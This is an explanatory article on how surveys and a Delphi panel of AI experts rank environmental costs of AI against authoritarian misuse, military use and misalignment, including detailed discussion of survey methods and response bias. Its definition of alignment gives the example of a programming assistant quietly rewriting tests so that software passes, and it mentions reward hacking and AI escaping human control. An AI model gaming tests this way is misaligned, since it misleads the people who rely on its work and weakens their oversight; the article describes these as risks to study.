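# How AI Safety Experts Rank Environmental Costs Against Authoritarian Misuse, Military Use and Alignment

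## Which experts, which risks and what it means to prioritise one

AI safety is the study of how to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence systems. Rulers can use AI to watch their populations, armies can use it to choose targets, and an advanced system might pursue goals that nobody intended. The data centres that train and run AI also use electricity and water, and members of the public often ask why AI safety specialists say so little about that. Experts have compared these dangers in surveys, panels and public statements, but their comparisons are easy to misread because "AI expert" means different people in different studies and "prioritise" covers several judgements.

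### Three groups of experts

AI researchers are the largest group. The term covers anyone who publishes on AI or works on it, and most do not specialise in its risks. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected about 21,800 names from the 2022 output of five leading AI conferences and one journal, so a researcher working on image recognition was as eligible as one studying extinction risk. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed a broader group that it called "AI experts". According to its *Q&A* on the survey, they were US-based authors and presenters at 21 conferences on subjects ranging from machine learning to the ethics of AI and its uses in finance. Pew warns that the results represent only the experts who responded, because no definitive list of AI experts exists.

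AI risk experts have experience with some kind of harm from AI, such as biased hiring software or weapons. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 of them for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Each needed at least two years in a relevant job, or three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. The panel included risk managers from financial companies, staff of government AI safety institutes, professors and policymakers. MIT's public web page about the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, calls them simply "AI experts".

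AI safety specialists are people whose main work is preventing severe harm from AI, through technical research or policy. They are the hardest experts to find. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*), so there are no proceedings from which to compile a list of specialists. The word "safety" in a survey's description doesn't establish that the respondents are specialists either. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers who identified themselves as belonging to "AI Safety & Ethics". Of these, 32 were technical researchers, and the rest worked on the social side of AI, governance or moral questions.

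The "AI experts" in a headline about AI fears may therefore be bank risk managers, full-time alignment researchers or people who build image classifiers. The groups also overlap, since a safety specialist who publishes at a big machine learning conference belongs to all three.

### Four kinds of risk

Environmental costs are the electricity, water, land and materials used to build and run AI systems, and the emissions that result. One example is a data centre in a dry region that cools its machines with water from the same supply as a nearby town. These costs are only part of what researchers mean by AI's environmental effects. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) sorts the effects into three levels: the computing itself, particular applications (such as software that balances an electricity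 grid), and long-run changes in how people and institutions behave. Of the 523 environmental studies it reviews, 58% deal with applications. Many of these describe tools built to save energy, which largely explains why 82% of the 523 studies present AI's environmental effects as positive. The 82% figure therefore does not show that data centres are harmless.

Authoritarian misuse is the use of AI by rulers, or would-be rulers, to watch, control or manipulate a population. For example, an interior ministry might run street-camera footage through face recognition to list everyone who attended a protest. A related risk is power concentration, in which a few companies, states or people gain outsized control through AI, with or without a dictator. Survey categories rarely match either idea exactly. MIT, for example, has one category for disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, whoever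 is behind it, and another for the centralisation of power.

Military use means the use of AI by armed forces, for instance in a drone that picks out and attacks a vehicle without a person approving the strike. The mismatch is worse here because the nearest category in the MIT list groups autonomous weapons with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An expert who chooses it may be thinking of a terrorist with a home laboratory rather than an army.

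Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers and users intend, and the risk is that this fails. For example, a programming assistant told to make software pass its tests might quietly rewrite the tests. The damage in that case is small, but safety specialists worry about the same fault in a system with far greater abilities and more access to the world. Saeri and colleagues list misalignment separately from "dangerous capabilities", meaning abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, so someone worried about alignment could reasonably choose either category.

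Any of the four could cause modest or enormous harm. Catastrophic risk means harm on a very large scale, but researchers have not agreed on how large. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democratic norms. A forecasting tournament they cite for comparison used 800 million deaths. Existential risk is narrower, covering only human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

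### Four meanings of "prioritise"

An expert who ranks one risk above another may think it is more likely to cause harm, or that the harm would be worse. The expert may simply worry about it more, or may think the next hour of work or the next dollar should go to it. People often switch between these meanings, including in survey reports.

The method Saeri and colleagues used shows how even the first two come apart. Each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (scored 1) to catastrophic (scored 5). Suppose an invented expert, Ruth, fills in the form for two risks:

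| | Negligible (1) | Minor (2) | Substantial (3) | Severe (4) | Catastrophic (5) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental costs | 0% | 10% | 60% | 25% | 5% | 3.25 |
| Alignment failure | 50% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 2.25 |

Ruth gives environmental costs a 90% chance of doing at least substantial harm, against 35% for alignment failure. Environmental costs also have a higher average score. But she thinks alignment failure is three times as likely to end in catastrophe, and she names it when asked what worries her most.

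Then Ruth has a research grant to award, and she could choose either cause without changing her beliefs about the size of the two dangers. She may fund alignment if plenty of engineers already work on efficient cooling and hardly anyone works on alignment. She may fund environmental work instead if she thinks that nobody knows how to make progress on alignment, while a cheap rule on water reporting would work next year.

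The average score deserves some suspicion because it gives more weight to moderate, nearly certain dangers than to unlikely disasters. On this scale, a catastrophe counts for only two points more than substantial harm. Yet the study defines substantial physical harm as 1 to 99 casualties and catastrophic harm as more than 1 million deaths, more than a ten-thousandfold difference. Anyone who thinks the worst cases should dominate will look at the catastrophic column instead.

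Saeri and colleagues also asked their experts to pick the three risks that most concerned them over the next five years. Experts chose these from the whole list, but scored severity only for risks within their own expertise. The researchers did not ask how tractable each risk is, which matters to grant-givers, and they say that their ranking reflects perceived danger and does not weigh costs against benefits.

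Grace and colleagues came closer. After briefly describing the alignment problem, they rightly used separate questions to ask whether it is important, how hard it is, and how valuable it is to work on today. But the last two questions compared alignment with other problems in AI, so the answers cannot show whether a dollar should go to alignment or to cutting the water use of data centres.

### Two research communities

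Work on catastrophic risk and work on AI's present social harms developed largely separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about highly capable AI as a threat to human existence. In 2016 a paper called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such worries into an engineering agenda. Its five problems included reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and how people can supervise systems at scale. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, also shaped the field. It treats reducing existential risk as a long-term moral priority. Specialists from that movement are likely to read "which risk matters most?" as a question about where additional money would do the most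 good, even when the person asking meant something else.

AI ethics has its roots in the study of technology and society. It grew faster once companies and governments began using AI systems and harms became visible, such as software treating racial groups unequally. Its two main conferences date from 2018. Bo and colleagues list the principles that united the field as fairness, transparency, privacy, accountability and, notably, sustainability.

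Environmental costs were mostly a concern of ethics researchers rather than safety researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 papers from the two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers that they assembled from earlier collections, laboratories and individual researchers. They found concerns such as climate and unequal environmental impacts almost entirely in the ethics papers, and concerns such as reward tampering and self-improving systems almost entirely in the safety papers. But much of the environmental research has come from neither community, and the people doing it may have no stake in the argument between the two. According to Luna Carmeno and colleagues, most of it originates in engineering and computer science.

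AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put 95.4% of the papers they studied in a category they call disengagement, and found that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field.

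Both sets of numbers probably make the split look more hostile than it is. Researchers who study the inner workings of a language model have little reason to discuss fairness in hiring, but their papers still count as "disengagement". When Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keyword, 51% of authors with at least two papers showed a mixture of safety and ethics terms. The fields have also grown closer lately, with a shared conference and safety research that now extends to governance. There is still a real division of labour and some bad feeling, partly over the charge that talk of extinction distracts from harms already under way. An AI safety specialist who says nothing about water may consider it a minor problem, or may just work in a field that has never covered it.

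### Delphi studies and non-response bias

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey in which a panel of experts answers questions over several rounds. Between rounds, the experts see a summary of the group's anonymous answers and can revise their own. The RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the method during the Cold War to estimate the chance and scale of a Soviet attack, as Shang (2023) recounts in *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*. Anonymity keeps junior panellists from simply deferring to famous ones, and the feedback lets panellists notice that they misread a question or consider an argument they had missed.

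The answers usually converge. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that in RAND's experiments most of the convergence happened between the first and second rounds, and that accuracy also improved wherever the researchers could check it. Nobody can yet check a forecast about AI in 2030. Agreement on such a forecast is worth knowing about because it shows that the experts have come to think alike, but they could all be wrong.

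Two weaknesses of the Delphi method matter for AI. The organisers choose panellists for their expertise rather than at random, so the results depend on whom they count as an expert, and Shang finds no accepted standard for that. Panellists also drop out, and Shang cites losses from 0% to 92% across Delphi studies. If those who disagree with the majority are the ones who leave, the panel reaches a false consensus. In the AI study, 214 of the 272 experts (79%) finished all three rounds.

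Surveys of every kind are prone to non-response bias, the distortion that arises when the people who answer differ from the people who don't. Imagine 1,000 experts, of whom 300 are very worried about some risk. If 40% of the worried experts reply and only 10% of the others do, the researchers receive 190 answers, 120 of them from worried experts. They would report that 63% of experts are very worried, when the true figure is 30%. If both groups replied at the same rate of 19%, the researchers would still receive 190 answers, but they would report the correct figure.

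The response rate is 19% in both cases, which is why a low rate does not by itself discredit a survey. A meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many earlier studies) by Groves and Peytcheva, cited in *A Comparison of Strategies for Recruiting Teachers Into Survey Panels*, found that response rates are a poor guide to how much bias a survey contains. Rybak (2023), in *Survey mode and nonresponse bias*, likewise calls the simple response rate a weak measure of a study's quality. To judge the bias, readers need to know whether people's reasons for answering were related to what they would say.

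Grace and colleagues had a response rate of 15%. They kept their invitations vague about the subject, so that worried researchers would have no special reason to open the survey, and offered $50 for taking part. They looked for signs of bias and found none large enough to change the results much. Saeri and colleagues could not be vague about the subject because they were recruiting experts on AI risk. About 20% of the 826 people they invited through channels they could track completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form, and the researchers concede that these volunteers may be more worried than experts in general.

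A panel of generally anxious volunteers will score every risk higher but may still rank the risks in the right order. The ranking goes wrong when the volunteers are especially worried about one risk, which might happen if news of the survey spread mainly among people who work on alignment, or mainly among people who study data centres.

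## Surveys of AI researchers at large

Environmental costs barely feature in the largest surveys of AI researchers. In some, researchers rated a list of risks, and the best-known list leaves environmental costs out. In others, researchers answered an open question in their own words, and fewer than 3% mentioned them. The two methods produce such different results that people have cited one survey as evidence that the field fears human extinction and another as evidence that it doesn't.

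Few of these respondents specialise in AI safety. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, a project of the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, only 10.3% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, according to the group's *FAQ* on its methods. A safety specialist would almost certainly have said this, so the figure is a rough upper limit on the share of specialists.

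### Ratings from a list

Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran an early survey in 2019 and posted the results in 2021. They wrote to 2,652 people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 took part, according to Grace and colleagues. The questions on governance covered surveillance and autonomous weapons. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed AI researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were much less concerned about other military work such as logistics software. The paper's other main findings concerned whom researchers trust to manage AI, how much priority safety research should get, and whether someone should check papers for possible harms before publication; none concerned energy or emissions.

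The most often quoted list comes from the 2023 survey, in which Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The possible answers were none, a little, substantial and extreme. False information, such as deepfakes, came top, with 86% choosing substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion got 79%. Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations got 73%, as did dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses.

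Alignment ranked below authoritarian control when the scenarios were sorted by extreme concern alone. Authoritarian control came third, a powerful system causing a catastrophe because its goals were set wrongly came seventh, and systems with the wrong goals gradually pushing people out of decisions came tenth. Still, all 11 scenarios drew substantial or extreme concern from more than 30% of respondents.

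None of the 11 scenarios is about the environment or armed forces, although the catastrophe scenario mentions an AI system that develops and uses powerful weapons. The survey therefore doesn't show how AI researchers would have ranked environmental costs. Respondents didn't choose the scenarios, so the omission doesn't mean that they consider those costs a low priority.

Respondents could also add an "other" scenario and rate it, but only 115 of them (about 9%) did. Even if all 115 had written about electricity and water, that 9% wouldn't be comparable to the 73% for authoritarian control, because adding a scenario means thinking of it, deciding that it belongs and typing it out, while rating a listed one takes a click.

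Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents might have rated a scenario as concerning because they thought it especially likely, especially disastrous or both, and the ratings don't distinguish between these reasons. Deepfakes may have come first simply because they were already widespread in October 2023.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) surveyed about 120 experts and 400 US voters on 18 scenarios, some of them environmental. It asked separately how likely each scenario was and how much damage it would do, since "concern" could mean either. Voters rated the risks as both more likely and more damaging than the experts did. The expert sample was small, however, and the surveys that reached thousands of researchers didn't use the same design.

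In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some questions about alignment alone. They gave respondents a short argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly advanced system may carry out a request to the letter and still not do what people wanted. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today than the others. On a broader question, 70% wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research.

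People will support more of most good things if they aren't asked what to cut, so the 70% figure is not a ranking.

### An open question

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers to name their own worries. They collected 43,325 papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, which had 165,226 authors. In June and July 2024 they wrote to 99,516 of these authors, chosen at random, and received 4,260 usable responses from people working in 92 countries. The group is broader than the conference authors in the AI Impacts survey because it includes scientists from other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it.

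The questionnaire included an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team first tried sorting the answers with software, but this didn't help, so they sorted them by hand into 51 categories, or codes. The results below cover the codes related to the four risks, along with the most common answers.

| Code | Share of the 3,718 answers |
|---|---|
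| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Manipulation | 1.9% |
| Energy and resources | 1.4% |
| Environment | 1.3% |
| Geopolitics | 0.2% |

Although the question asked for one thing, many people named several, and coders could give each answer up to three codes. The percentages for all the codes add up to about 137%, so the average answer had between one and two codes. Adding the percentages for different codes can therefore count the same answer twice. "Energy and resources" and "environment" together cover 2.7% of answers, about 100 people, if nobody mentioned both, and 1.4% if everyone who mentioned one also mentioned the other.

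By the same arithmetic, between 4.0% and 7.4% of these researchers named "alignment and control" or "existential risk" as their main worry. Even the low end is above the environmental maximum of 2.7%, so more of them named alignment or extinction than named the environment, however the codes overlap. The gap could be as small as 1.3 percentage points, or about 50 people.

A code's place in the table depends heavily on how finely the coders divided the subject. Fears about advanced AI ended up in several codes, including "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) as well as the two above. Merged into one category, they could reach 12.0% and overtake malicious use. But one could equally merge the codes about how people use AI, as O'Donovan and colleagues did for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. They found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least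 one of these. No reasonable merger would raise the environment's share as much. A few mentions of it may sit under other codes, such as one answer under "costs" that ends with a remark on how much large models consume, but that code covers only 0.6% of answers.

Military use has no code of its own. Some of it falls under "malicious use", which the team defined as intentional harm by members of the public or criminals. That definition excludes armies, but the team illustrated the code with a researcher's complaint about "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations". The published table doesn't separate people who wrote about weapons from those who wrote about scammers. Authoritarian misuse is also spread across several codes. A researcher afraid of a police state might be counted under manipulation, privacy, power concentration or malicious use, and the sample answer for power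 concentration is about corporations. The responses to the open question therefore support ranking alignment above environmental costs, but they can't show where military use and authoritarian misuse rank.

Researchers in the survey were also asked how government funding for AI should change in different areas. They were keen on funding healthcare and education, and much less keen on funding military AI. This fits the hostility to autonomous weapons that Zhang and colleagues found five years earlier. The answers are an imperfect measure of fear, however, since a researcher might oppose more funding for military AI because it is dangerous or because armies already have plenty of money.

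The answers about the environment came almost entirely from people at universities and research organisations. About 2% of them named it, against 0% (after rounding) of those in companies. If there were no real difference between the groups, a gap that large would occur by chance about 1 time in 50,000. The team compared many codes across several groups, which makes chance findings more likely, but this result is strong enough to hold up even allowing for that. Company researchers were more likely than the others to name hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%).

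It is unclear why so few people in companies named the environment. They may know more about how quickly computing becomes efficient, or they may not want to criticise their employer's data centres, even anonymously. People who care a great deal about emissions may also avoid those jobs. Since 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, a sample drawn from the companies that run the largest data centres would probably have ranked the environment even lower.

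### The same people, asked both ways

The London survey also included questions with lists of options, so we can see how a list affects the same group's answers. One question listed negative effects that AI might have on people's lives, taken from a 2023 survey of the British public by the UK's Office for National Statistics. Researchers' top three choices were disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime.

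Only privacy did comparably well in the open answers, with 4.0%, and worries about where training data comes from drew another 1.1%. Security drew 1.2% and fraud 0.9%, although some of the worry about crime must have been counted under "malicious use". The public's misunderstanding of AI (5.4%) and hype (5.1%) both ranked above privacy.

The gap is wider for inequality. A large majority of the researchers agreed that they worry some members of the public will be more negatively affected by AI than others, but only 3.8% named inequality when they had to name a worry themselves. A majority also agreed that the technology industry has too much influence on research priorities, while 3.9% named the concentration of power as a worry and 2.1% named the behaviour of big technology companies.

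These pairs of answers are consistent. Respondents can agree with as many statements as they like, but an open question leaves room for only one main answer. People also forget things they would have ticked on a list. Environmental costs might well follow the same pattern as inequality, with few researchers naming them first and a majority calling them a serious concern when asked. Something similar happens with the public. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that most US adults call minimising environmental harm highly important when a pollster brings it up.

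Survey respondents tend to rate a risk as more important when it is listed for them, and when the question is open they are more likely to name whatever they have been thinking about recently. The fairest test would have the same people rate environmental costs, weapons, surveillance and misalignment from a single list, which is roughly what the Delphi panel of 272 AI risk experts did.

The researchers and the British public had the same top three harms. The public ranked worse customer service fourth, while the researchers chose less contact between people. Neither group had the environment in its top four. O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading the comparison too precisely, since their survey was global and the public one was British.

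The researchers were more optimistic about AI than the British public. Among the public, 36% didn't believe AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers. While 87% of the researchers thought that the benefits of AI match or outweigh its risks, only 57% of the public did. But in a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which the London team cites, 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

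### The claim that only 3% worry about extinction

The 3.4% figure for existential risk attracted the most notice. O'Donovan and colleagues write in their abstract that only 3% of AI researchers "prioritise existential risks", and present this as a correction to the field of AI safety. Karanam goes further in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which is subtitled "Our survey suggests not".

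The survey asked respondents for only their greatest worry, so it does not show what else worried them. If 60 of 100 researchers feared extinction a good deal but feared mass unemployment slightly more, none of those 60 would name extinction. A careless reader would then conclude that none of them was concerned about it.

Other surveys show that many researchers take the possibility seriously. In the 2023 survey, eight months before the London one, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run result of AI surpassing people at every task would be extremely bad (for example, human extinction), and 38% put the chance at 10% or more. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, the study of language by computer, in which 36% found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only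 327 of a possible 6,323 people answered, so the figure is uncertain, but it is more than ten times 3%.

These numbers are compatible, because someone can think there is a 5% chance of disaster in the distant future and still worry most about fake videos at the next election.

Karanam, who did most of the coding, concedes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group was worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. Answers also varied with beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks, though the survey left the term undefined). Of the researchers who consider it inevitable, 5% worried most about extinction or alignment, compared with 1% of those who don't. In the latter group, 10% named hype.

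The 3.4% result shows that AI researchers in mid-2024 were not preoccupied with extinction. People who relied on newspaper headlines would have expected a higher figure, so the finding is useful. But it doesn't prove that researchers are relaxed about extinction, just as the 1.3% result for the environment doesn't prove that they are relaxed about carbon emissions. The two results differ by about 80 people out of 3,718.

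### Disputes over framing and response rates

Each team has criticised the other's work, and neither is neutral. The London team fairly describes AI Impacts as focused on existential risk. The London team itself argues that policymakers should stop speculating about future dangers and deal with the social dangers already visible.

O'Donovan and colleagues object mainly to the framing of questions that ask researchers for the probability of human extinction. They argue that such questions treat researchers as though they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hide how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported similar objections from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich and from Tim van Erven, a researcher who had taken part and later regretted it.

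AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are unreliable, because researchers' predictions change with the wording of the question and differ so widely that most must be wrong. It argues that government decisions depend on guesses about the future anyway, so governments may as well hear the guesses of people who know the subject. It adds that many commentators used to assume nobody working on AI was worried about extinction, and that even rough survey results are enough to refute this.

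Half of the respondents rated the everyday scenarios, including misinformation, inequality and authoritarian rulers, before extinction came up, which weakens the suspicion that the questionnaire primed people to think about doom. The median answers to four differently worded questions about extinction or an equally bad outcome were 5% or 10%.

An experiment by Karger and colleagues raises a harder problem. When they told some people about other unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", estimates of the chance of extinction fell almost a millionfold. AI Impacts replies that, as far as it knows, the effect has appeared only once, and that somebody who meant 0.0001% would have typed 0 or 1 rather than 5. That's a reasonable answer, but such a large effect is still a reason to be wary of relying on the exact 5%.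 The problem doesn't affect the 11 scenarios, because respondents rated those in words.

The surveys' response rates are also disputed. AI Impacts contrasts its response rate of 15% with 4% for the London survey, but the London paper reports 7.6%. Both London figures are correct, but they count different groups. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 began the survey (7.6%), 5,318 finished it (5.3%) and 4,260 were included in the analysis (4.3%). In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 15% answered at least one question and 14% reached the end. The completion rates are therefore roughly 14% for AI Impacts and 5% for the London survey.

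AI Impacts also objects that the London team chose its population by an opaque process and discarded 20% of completed surveys. In the 2026 paper, the team largely answers the first objection by identifying the categories of paper it used and saying that it picked authors from them at random. On the second, it says it kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form.

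AI Impacts has done more than its critics to look for bias. It paid respondents, kept its invitations vague, and looked up the backgrounds of many people who hadn't replied. Women took part at about two thirds of the usual rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only around a tenth of the people invited. The most persuasive check concerns respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines, and so had no special reason to answer a survey about them. Their median estimate for extinction or something similar was also 5%. AI Impacts still concedes that it can't rule out bias entirely.

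The London team offered no payment and acknowledges that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to represent the whole field. If researchers whose main worry is environmental were only half as likely to reply as everybody else, their true share would be about 5% rather than 2.7%. That would still be a small minority, but it could put them above the lowest estimate for alignment and extinction, which was 4.0%. A strong response bias could therefore change the order of those two concerns.

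The surveys' age is a more serious weakness, since researchers answered these questions in October 2023 and the summer of 2024. Ortutay and Sanders describe data centres as a prominent issue in the 2026 American elections, and the risk of AI escaping human control as an increasingly pressing concern. Researchers could have become more worried about either issue since the surveys, or about both.

### Support for slowing down

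In a more recent survey, more than half of the AI researchers polled favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems), according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026). This suggests that opinion has shifted on at least this question.

Earlier surveys found less support for a slowdown. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower rate than the current one while 39% chose a faster one. Tech Brew (2025) reported that in the 2024 London survey, about four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed. The three surveys asked different questions. Respondents can oppose developing AI "as quickly as possible" and still be happy with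 the present speed, and a question about frontier systems leaves out most of what AI researchers do. Even so, a majority for slowing or stopping is well above the 35% who chose a slower rate in 2023.

Support for a slowdown is weak evidence of how researchers rank the four risks. Slower development would give engineers more time to work on alignment and mean fewer new data centres drawing on the grid, so researchers could support it because they fear self-improving machines or because they fear rising emissions.

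## A panel of 272 AI risk experts compares 24 risks

Unlike the large surveys, the Delphi panel that Saeri and colleagues assembled scored environmental harm on the same scale as weapons, disinformation and misalignment. The panel gave environmental harm a 12% chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030, assuming that companies and governments make reasonable efforts to reduce the dangers. That is the same as the figure for weapons and cyberattacks and higher than the 9% for misalignment. But at most 34 of the 272 experts contributed to the environmental figure, and environmental harm was not in the top five when the whole panel picked its main concerns.

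### How the panel worked

MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the study with the University of Queensland. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and the results came out in June 2026. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed the design, but the researchers say it had no influence on the data or the analysis.

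The team posted the public sign-up form, emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, asked panellists to nominate colleagues, and approached people through professional networks. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, though 79% were in Europe or North America. Of those who gave their type of employer, 69% worked at universities or other research organisations and 4% (nine people) worked at companies building the most advanced AI.

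The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. "Environmental harm" means harm from developing and running AI systems, for example through data centres' energy use or the materials and carbon footprint of hardware. The definition doesn't mention water, although at least one panellist wrote about it.

Written descriptions of the five severity levels covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

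| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor and reversible at most |
| Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Moderate to significant, at least partly reversible |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Long-term, up to severe damage to an ecosystem |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Widespread ecosystem collapse or irreversible habitat damage |
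| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Devastation of a continent, up to global ecological collapse |

If a risk could do several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech told panellists to rate it by the most severe one. Environmental harm could therefore count as catastrophic if it cost $100 billion, even if no ecosystem collapsed.

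Experts scored each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments take no further measures aimed at AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. Between rounds, the experts received charts of everyone's answers, the anonymous comments and an AI-written summary of those comments.

### The chances of catastrophe

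The table gives the average probability that the experts assigned to catastrophic harm by 2030.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Experts claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 34 |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 125 |
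| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |

The 17% for environmental harm comes from a report on the study by the trade news site PPC Land. PPC Land misidentifies the panel's top concern, so its figures call for some caution, but this one is plausible. It implies a 5-point drop under mitigation, which is consistent with Saeri and colleagues leaving environmental harm off their list of the largest drops, all of which were 8 points or more. The misalignment figure follows from their statement that it fell 8 points to 9%.

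The experts rate environmental harm and misalignment as about equally risky under business as usual. They expect mitigation to remove nearly half of the risk from misalignment but less than a third of the risk from environmental harm.

Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons why some risks fell further than others. Experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or the risks may have started higher and so had further to fall. The last reason can't explain the gap between misalignment and environmental harm, since both started at about 17%.

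Environmental harm also looks less alarming by its average score from 1 to 5. It was not among the five highest averages, which ranged from 3.49 for dangerous capabilities to 3.44 for false information. But experts gave environmental harm a higher chance of catastrophe than false information, which had only 12.8%. Since environmental harm's average was no higher, its raters must have placed more of their remaining points at the lower levels, so they saw a wide range of possible outcomes, from tolerable to catastrophic.

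It is hard to tell from these numbers how the experts rated military use. The 21% figure covers both weapons and cyberattacks, and the five comments that the researchers published as representative of that category are mostly about hacking. Experts who wrote about armies often did so under other headings. Under dangerous capabilities, one estimated that AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Another, explaining a 40% chance of catastrophe from governance failure, described states secretly developing autonomous weapons that could threaten people far from the battlefield.

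Comments on authoritarian misuse were just as scattered. Panellists raised the treatment of the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in China, under discrimination and "fascist governments" under false information. The closest category was disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. Its figure with mitigation must lie between 5% and 10%, because all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more and it was not among the five that stayed above 10% (the four in the table, plus inequality and unemployment at 11%). One panellist thought AI was overwhelmingly likely to undermine elections, but that access controls and transparency rules "would go a long way" toward preventing this.

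### The 34 people who rated environmental harm

Panellists scored only the risks in which they claimed expertise, an average of more than eight each. Only 34 people, or 12.5% of the panel, claimed expertise in environmental harm, the fewest for any of the 24 risks. By comparison, 48 claimed expertise in the welfare and rights of AI systems.

A few people can easily shift an average of 34 answers. If two of them each lowered their estimate by 51 percentage points, the three-point lead over misalignment would disappear. The average for misalignment is much steadier because it comes from 125 raters, so one person switching from 0% to 100% would move it by only 0.8 points.

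Saeri and colleagues published ranges showing how much some of the averages might vary with a different draw of experts. For power centralization, which had 80 raters, the 95% range is 12.1% to 24.8%. Such ranges narrow with the square root of the number of raters, so 34 raters who disagreed as much would produce a range about 1.5 times as wide, or roughly 7% to 27% around an average of 17%. The figures for all six risks in the table fall within that range.

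The list of five risks above 10% is fragile for the same reason. It has attracted attention because it includes environmental harm, at 12%, and leaves out misalignment, at 9%. If one environmental rater had changed their answer from 80% to 5%, environmental harm would probably have dropped off the list. The researchers call 10% a reference level rather than an objective threshold, and say that small changes to the definitions could push a risk across it.

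The two risks also had mostly different raters, so a gap between the averages could reflect a difference between the risks or between the people scoring them. One group may just be more pessimistic, or more willing to use large numbers, and adding more raters wouldn't solve that problem.

### Why mitigation seemed to do so little

The experts' written comments may help explain why environmental harm barely fell. One wrote that heavy infrastructure and large models would keep using energy and straining resources. On this view, the harm comes from AI working normally, and a cost-effective measure might make each computation use less energy without reducing total energy use.

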